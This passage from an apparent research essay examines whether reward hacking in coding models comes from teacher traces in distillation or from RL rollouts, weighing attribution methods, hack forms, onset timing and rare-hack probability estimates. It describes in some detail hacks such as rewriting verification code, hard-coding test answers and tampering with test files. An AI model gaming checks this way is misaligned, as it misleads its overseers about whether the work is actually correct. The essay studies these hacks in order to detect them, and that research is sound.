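| AUC from gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Gradient direction, which is meant to identify the behaviour, did better than chance on two seeds but beat gradient size on only one. None of the three seeds met the criteria that Nautiyal had set in advance. With a new set of responses from the seed 1 checkpoint, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is consistent with chance. A researcher with a single run or a single set of responses could have concluded either that gradient direction works or that it doesn't.

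One promising result came from individual tokens. On all three seeds, the gradient for the QZXBT tokens had cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from places where the model had produced the word. When Nautiyal built the target by placing QZXBT at the start of a reply, the cosines were near zero or negative. The few relevant tokens in a whole response have little effect on the total gradient, so scoring only the lines that special-case a test may work better than scoring whole programs. But QZXBT is a single token, and Nautiyal presents this as a lead, not an established method.

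Nautiyal's checklist for attribution in RL applies to special-casing as follows:

| Check | For special-casing |
|---|---|
| Beat a ranking by gradient size | Large updates should not be enough to identify a hack |
| Check what score is achievable | Record gradients per rollout, since per-step gradients can't separate hacks from honest attempts |
| Cover the relevant parameters | An early version of the toolkit missed the trigger's parameters entirely |
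| Build the target in context | Use special-cased code as the student actually writes it |
| Control for fluency | Compare hacks with honest programs that the student finds equally probable |
| Repeat training and sampling | Use several seeds and several sets of responses |

These results come from one small model, one planted word and one RL algorithm. They show that a ranking can be well above chance and still contain little information about which rollouts caused a behaviour. They don't show that attribution in RL is impossible.

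### Why comparing scores favours inheritance

The backdoor and QZXBT experiments used different models and behaviours, so they don't directly measure how much better attribution works on SFT data. But for several reasons, high scores for teacher traces and low scores for rollouts would not prove inheritance.

Using a log-probability or a loss as B, which is common because both are easy to differentiate, can make SFT look like the main source of a hack. If TracIn covered every training step exactly, the scores of all the examples would add up to the total change in B. Suppose SFT raises the probability of a hack from 0.001% to 1%, and RL raises it from 1% to 60%. If B is the probability, SFT accounts for about 1 percentage point of the rise and RL for 59. If B is the natural logarithm of the probability, SFT accounts for a rise of 6.9 and RL for 4.1. Neither split shows whether the student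 would have hacked without the traces.

Repetition and unfamiliar text also raise the scores of traces. The students in Countdown-Code trained on each trace five times, and TracIn counts every use. A student also assigns lower probability to a teacher's writing than to its own. In SFT, the gradient on a token's output score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so the gradient is nine times larger for a token with probability 0.1 than for one with probability 0.9.

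The effect of RL is also spread over many more examples. If 190 traces together raised B as much as 20,000 hacking rollouts did together, the average trace would score about 105 times as high as the average rollout, and a list of the top 100 examples might contain only traces. Adding up the scores for each source would correct for this, but it would also add up any error the rollouts share, such as one caused by fluency.

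### A fair test on special-casing

To find out whether attribution can identify the source of special-casing, researchers would have to apply it to students whose history they control. Three students from the same base model would be enough to start with:

| Teacher traces | RL tests | Source the method should find |
|---|---|---|
| Include special-casing | Loophole closed | Traces |
| Honest solutions to the same problems | Loophole open | Rollouts |
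| Include special-casing | Loophole open | Whatever separate retraining shows |

The first student would need training on enough contaminated traces that it kept hacking after RL on sound tests. The second would have to discover special-casing in RL. This is realistic, since when Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems with example tests in the prompt, hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed the examples, but eventually became the dominant behaviour. As in *From Rebound to Remedy*, the base model should not already have been trained with RL against automatic checks.

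Each special-cased program would need a matched control, meaning an honest solution to the same problem with similar length and probability under the student. Researchers should match teacher traces and rollouts in the same way, and count repeated uses equally. They could then score only the special-cased lines and the corresponding honest lines. Labelling these lines automatically seems feasible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used coding transcripts in which a model judge had marked the hacking segments, with an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels.

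Retraining should be the final check. For each source, researchers would retrain in separate runs without the top-scoring examples, without the same number chosen at random, and without the same number chosen by gradient size. After removing teacher traces, they would have to repeat the RL with new rollouts.

Removing rollouts is more complicated, because a retrained student won't write the same ones again. Researchers would need a rule that scores and removes new rollouts during training, and they should apply it before GRPO computes the group average. If the only passing rollout in a group of eight is a hack, removing it before averaging leaves seven failures with equal rewards, so the group produces no update. Removing it afterwards leaves each failure with an advantage of −1/8, so the hack still affects training.

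No known study traces special-casing to both SFT traces and RL rollouts in this way. Deng and colleagues come closest on the RL side. They fitted a simulator to a small number of RL runs and used it to estimate how much rewarding a hack on one prompt would increase hacking on others. Sample programs from the three highest-ranked prompts included one that returned stored answers for particular inputs and one that returned its input in nearly every case. In real RL runs using four prompt orders chosen with the simulator, hacks took 96.6% longer on average to reach half of all rollouts. This supports the simulator's overall predictions, but the ranking of individual prompts needs to be tested separately by removing the top prompts and retraining.

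Nautiyal's experiment includes both possible sources of a hack, SFT examples and RL rollouts, but scored only the rollouts. Scoring the ten SFT examples as well, then retraining without them, would take little compute and provide a first test of whether attribution can divide a behaviour correctly between SFT and RL.

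## Signs in the hacks themselves: form, timing and starting probability

Attribution requires the training data, and ablations require new training runs. Other evidence requires only samples from the student at several stages of training: how the student cheats, when it starts cheating, and how likely the hack was before RL.

### The form of the hack

Khalifa and colleagues compared how two of their Countdown students cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked only after both distillation and RL, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack from RL alone. In this table, the hack rate is a share of all attempts. The last three columns are shares of the hacks, and one hack can count in more than one column.

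| Student | Temperature | Hack rate | Disabled the check | Changed the target | Changed the input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, distillation and RL | 0 | 96.3% | 99.97% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, distillation and RL | 1 | 85.0% | 99.96% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 3B, RL only | 0 | 60.7% | 0% | 100% | 6.8% |
| 3B, RL only | 1 | 60.0% | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |

The 7B student cheated in the same way as its teacher, o4-mini, by changing the verification code or making it return True. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the student learned both a tendency to cheat and a particular way of doing it from the teacher's hacks.

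The match suggests inheritance because SFT on the teacher's traces makes the student more likely to use the teacher's version of a hack than other versions when RL begins. A student without demonstrations has to find a hack in its own attempts. The 3B student changed a target of 57 to 175, the last of three sums it had tried, so its hack came from a failed attempt to solve the puzzle.

Sensitivity to temperature isn't a reliable sign of inheritance. Sampling at a temperature of 1 lowered the 7B student's hack rate by 11.3 percentage points and the 3B student's by only 0.7, although the form of the hack was about equally fixed in both. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that distillation followed by RL had concentrated the 7B student's probability on a single stereotyped response, but a model with nearly all its probability on one response should behave almost the same when the temperature changes.

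A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the two students are different models. One is more than twice the size of the other, and Khalifa and colleagues used LoRA only for the larger one. A 7B model might tend to rewrite the checker even without a teacher. The same study's setup would allow a better test, because the researchers also distilled Qwen2.5-3B on traces with 5% to 20% hacks and then ran RL. If that student switched from changing the target to rewriting the checker, the teacher's hacks would be the likely reason. The researchers report its hack rates but not the form of its hacks.

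A match is also weak evidence of inheritance if students often learn the same hack in RL. Suppose that inheritance and RL start out equally likely, and that 95% of students with an inherited hack rewrite the checker. If only 5% of students that learned to hack in RL do the same, seeing a rewritten checker raises the probability of inheritance from 50% to 95%. If 60% of them do, the probability rises only to 61%. Overwriting the grader was the main loophole available in the LeetCode environment where Qwen3-4B did so without any added teacher traces, so this form of hack would be almost no evidence of its origin there.

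The form of the hacks can also change during RL. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on contest problems with the same three loopholes that Golechha and colleagues used: an early exit, an object that equals everything, and a `conftest.py` file. After about 180 steps, the model was hacking in about 40% of its attempts. They then made three copies of the model, closed a different pair of loopholes for each, and continued the RL. Sixty steps later, 85–91% of each copy's hacks used the one loophole still open to it.

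A student could therefore inherit one hack and finish RL with another. If its teacher tampered with tests but its own RL used read-only tests, RL might turn a general willingness to cheat into special-casing. Someone who compared only the final hacks with the teacher's would wrongly rule out inheritance.

A new task can also change a hack's form. The Countdown students that rewrote the checker mostly hard-coded answers on HumanEval. The measurement may explain part of this change, because the judge was told to flag copied test values and constant return values, and could have ignored a rewritten test file. Some of the wording did carry over. In Countdown, the 7B student had written about overriding the test suite, and on HumanEval its largest-divisor function contains a comment about overriding the implementation to make the test pass. This is only one example, but comments and reasoning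 might preserve traces of a teacher after the code has changed.

### Finer resemblances to a teacher

Research on identifying a model's teacher suggests which resemblances are informative. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that shared word sequences were unreliable, but that students picked up their teachers' preferred part-of-speech patterns, such as putting two adjectives before a noun. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also found teacher-specific grammatical patterns in students, but longer lists of patterns eventually included ones that many models share.

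Coding agents can also inherit ways of acting. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a student trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recorded work used every type of action its teacher used. But two agents with the same tools would share many action types anyway, and on a finer measure, the student's successful runs shared only about 20% of the teacher's tool signatures.

The most useful lesson is to measure resemblance against the student's own past. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, scored each candidate teacher's text y, written in answer to a prompt x, by

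ℓ_reference(y | x) − ℓ_student(y | x)

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, and the reference is an earlier or less distilled relative of the student. Suppose teacher A's text has a loss of 0.50 under the reference and 0.48 under the student, and teacher B's text has losses of 1.20 and 0.90. Training lowered the loss by 0.30 on B's text and by 0.02 on A's, so B is the more likely teacher. The student's loss is lower on A's text only because that text is more predictable.

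Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students, each with four candidate teachers. Likelihood under the student alone identified the right teacher for only two students, fewer than expected from guessing. The difference from the reference identified the right teacher for all 19.

Scoring the teacher's hacks separately from its honest traces could make a similar comparison more specific to reward hacking. Researchers should score both at the SFT checkpoint, because later RL raises the probability of whichever hacks it rewards, including ones the student found by itself. Rawat and colleagues tested only students with a single teacher and no training after distillation, so the method may work less well on a student that has since gone through RL.

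### When the hack first appears

A hack that the student already produces at the SFT checkpoint can't have come from later RL. It may still have come from pretraining, so researchers also need to test the checkpoint from before distillation.

If the SFT checkpoint produces no hacks, the conclusion depends on the number of attempts. Let p be the probability of a hack, and suppose that n independent attempts contain none. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, which gives

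p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the same bound for the rate of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends 3/n for samples larger than 30.

The next table shows how many hacks could still turn up in RL if p were at this limit and stayed there, with 256 rollouts per step:

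| Attempts without a hack | Upper limit for p | Expected hacks per RL step | Expected hacks in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.7 | 768 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.77 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.077 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.0077 | 0.77 |

A student could therefore produce no hacks in 1,000 attempts and still hack in most RL steps. Researchers would need about 77,000 attempts without a hack to be 95% confident that the expected number of hacks over 100 steps is below one. In Countdown-Code, a student that hacked at the 1.2% rate found in its training data would have about a 30% chance of producing no hacks in 100 attempts.

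The bound can also be too optimistic because it assumes that the detector catches every hack. If the detector catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Repeated attempts at the same few problems are also not independent evidence about other problems. At temperature 0, a hack with a substantial probability might never appear, so tests for rare hacks should use the sampling settings of the RL run.

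Drug-safety researchers apply the rule to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Doing the same for reward hacking is useful because students often cheat when they can't solve a problem. If only 50 of 1,000 clean attempts were on problems too hard for the student, the limit for hard problems is about 6%, compared with 0.3% overall.

The onset of hacking during RL is harder to interpret, because no particular step number separates inherited hacking from learned hacking. The distilled Countdown students that learned to hack began within about 100 steps, and Qwen3-4B also took only 80 to 100 steps to start hacking on LeetCode problems without any added demonstrations.

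Partway through RL, a model can also have learned a lot about how to hack even though it rarely does so. Beigi and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of programs that passed the exploitable tests but failed the full ones. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what trick would explain this. They scored each checkpoint by the share of programs for which model judges rated all three answers as good. Checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of attempts but scored high reached an average hack rate of 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of attempts but scored low reached only 25%. All these checkpoints came from before sustained hacking began, so the comparison doesn't show how often a high score would be a false alarm in a model that never goes on to hack.

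In another experiment, they took a copy of the model that hacked in 40% of its attempts and switched its reward to the full tests. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its score on the three questions hardly changed. When they brought back the exploitable tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

An unusually fast onset may therefore be a sign that the student learned something about hacking in earlier training. But that training could have been RL, as it was here, and many released models have already been through some RL. So a student that shows no hacking before its own RL and then hacks within 20 steps hasn't necessarily inherited the hack from a teacher.

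### Estimating the probability of a rare hack

Ordinary sampling takes 20,000 attempts on average to find a hack with a probability of 0.005%. EleutherAI tried to estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts by starting the model's reasoning in a direction that leads to hacks and then correcting for how unlikely that start was.

EleutherAI first made a donor model by training a copy of the student on exploits without any reasoning. When the donor could reason again, its reasoning often led to exploits but still resembled the student's own. EleutherAI then took the first few words of this reasoning as a prefix and let the student continue from there.

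The correction is called importance sampling. Each successful exploit counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, where q(y) is the donor's probability of writing the prefix y and p(y) is the student's. Suppose the donor writes a certain prefix 10% of the time, the student would write it 0.01% of the time, and half of the student's continuations from it are exploits. Out of 1,000 donor prefixes, about 100 are this one, and about 50 of those lead to exploits. Each exploit counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.005%, which is the student's actual rate of hacks that begin this way.

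The student was gpt-oss-20b, which EleutherAI trained by SFT on one set of exploit types and tested on others. For comparison, it also measured the exploit rate by ordinary sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

EleutherAI describes the early estimates as two to five orders of magnitude too low. The late estimates were too high, and some exceeded 100%, which can happen when a few exploits receive very large weights.

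The early estimates failed because the prefixes contained deliberate reasoning about exploits, while most of the early exploits began without it. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. The student at first exploited the tests more or less by accident. The method missed most of these cases, and so would a search of a student's early hacks for signs of intent.

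The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would later exceed a 10% rate. By about checkpoint 14, the predictions ranked every type that did so above every type that didn't, an AUC of 1.00. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prefixes instead of the donor, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

But there were only 16 cases, six positive and ten negative, and eight of the negatives came from control models that had never trained on exploits. As EleutherAI acknowledges, the method mainly had to distinguish models trained on exploits from models trained on something else. This is easier than predicting hacking in RL, though closer to the question of inheritance. A more relevant test would train the control models on honest solutions to the same coding problems, since EleutherAI's controls also differed in subject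 and style. The donor also has to learn from known exploits, so the method may miss a hack that nobody has thought of.

### From starting probability to onset

Even if researchers could measure the starting probability exactly, they couldn't predict the onset from it alone. In Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, words with a higher starting rate took off sooner, but those runs all used the same model and writing task, with only the word changed. Besides "midnight" and "Tuesday", Prime Intellect rewarded "copper", which appeared in 0.31% of stories at first and took 45 steps to reach 50%, and "forgotten", which started at 7.81% and took 11 steps. Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saved roughly three to five steps.

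Deng and colleagues tested the relationship in 325 RL runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. In one environment the models could overwrite the tests, and in the other they could hard-code the examples in the prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Some models reached onset later than others that had hacked less before RL. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per problem also shifted the onset for the same starting model.

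Their simulator, SimHack, combines the starting probabilities with the rest of the recipe. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from them, compares the rewards within each group as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all the problems. It learns the size of these updates from a few real runs.

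Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the 4B model, with an average error of 11.3%. Using the median of five real runs to predict the median of five further runs of the same recipe gave a larger average error, 23.5%. For one recipe both errors were zero, probably because its runs never reached the onset and so all counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

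Given the 23.5% figure, if a distilled student starts hacking at step 80 and an undistilled one at step 100, the gap is within the normal variation between small groups of runs. SimHack's better predictions required careful measurement of the starting point. For the environment with the overwriting loophole, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts per problem before RL, about a million in total.

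A high starting probability therefore shows that the student was prone to hacking before its own RL, but not whether the teacher made it so. Two students trained on the same examples can still differ before RL, as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B did in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments. The increase in hacking probability during distillation is better evidence of inheritance. If a student hacks in 1% of attempts after distillation and the original model did so in 0.9%, distillation added little. If the original rate was 0.001%, distillation probably supplied the hack or made it much easier to find, though only comparison with a student trained on clean traces can show whether the teacher's hacks were responsible.

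Even a large increase doesn't show that the student's later hacking depended on that increase, because the student might have learned the hack during RL anyway. A low starting rate doesn't rule out inheritance either, since the distilled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked at the start of its RL in Countdown-Code.
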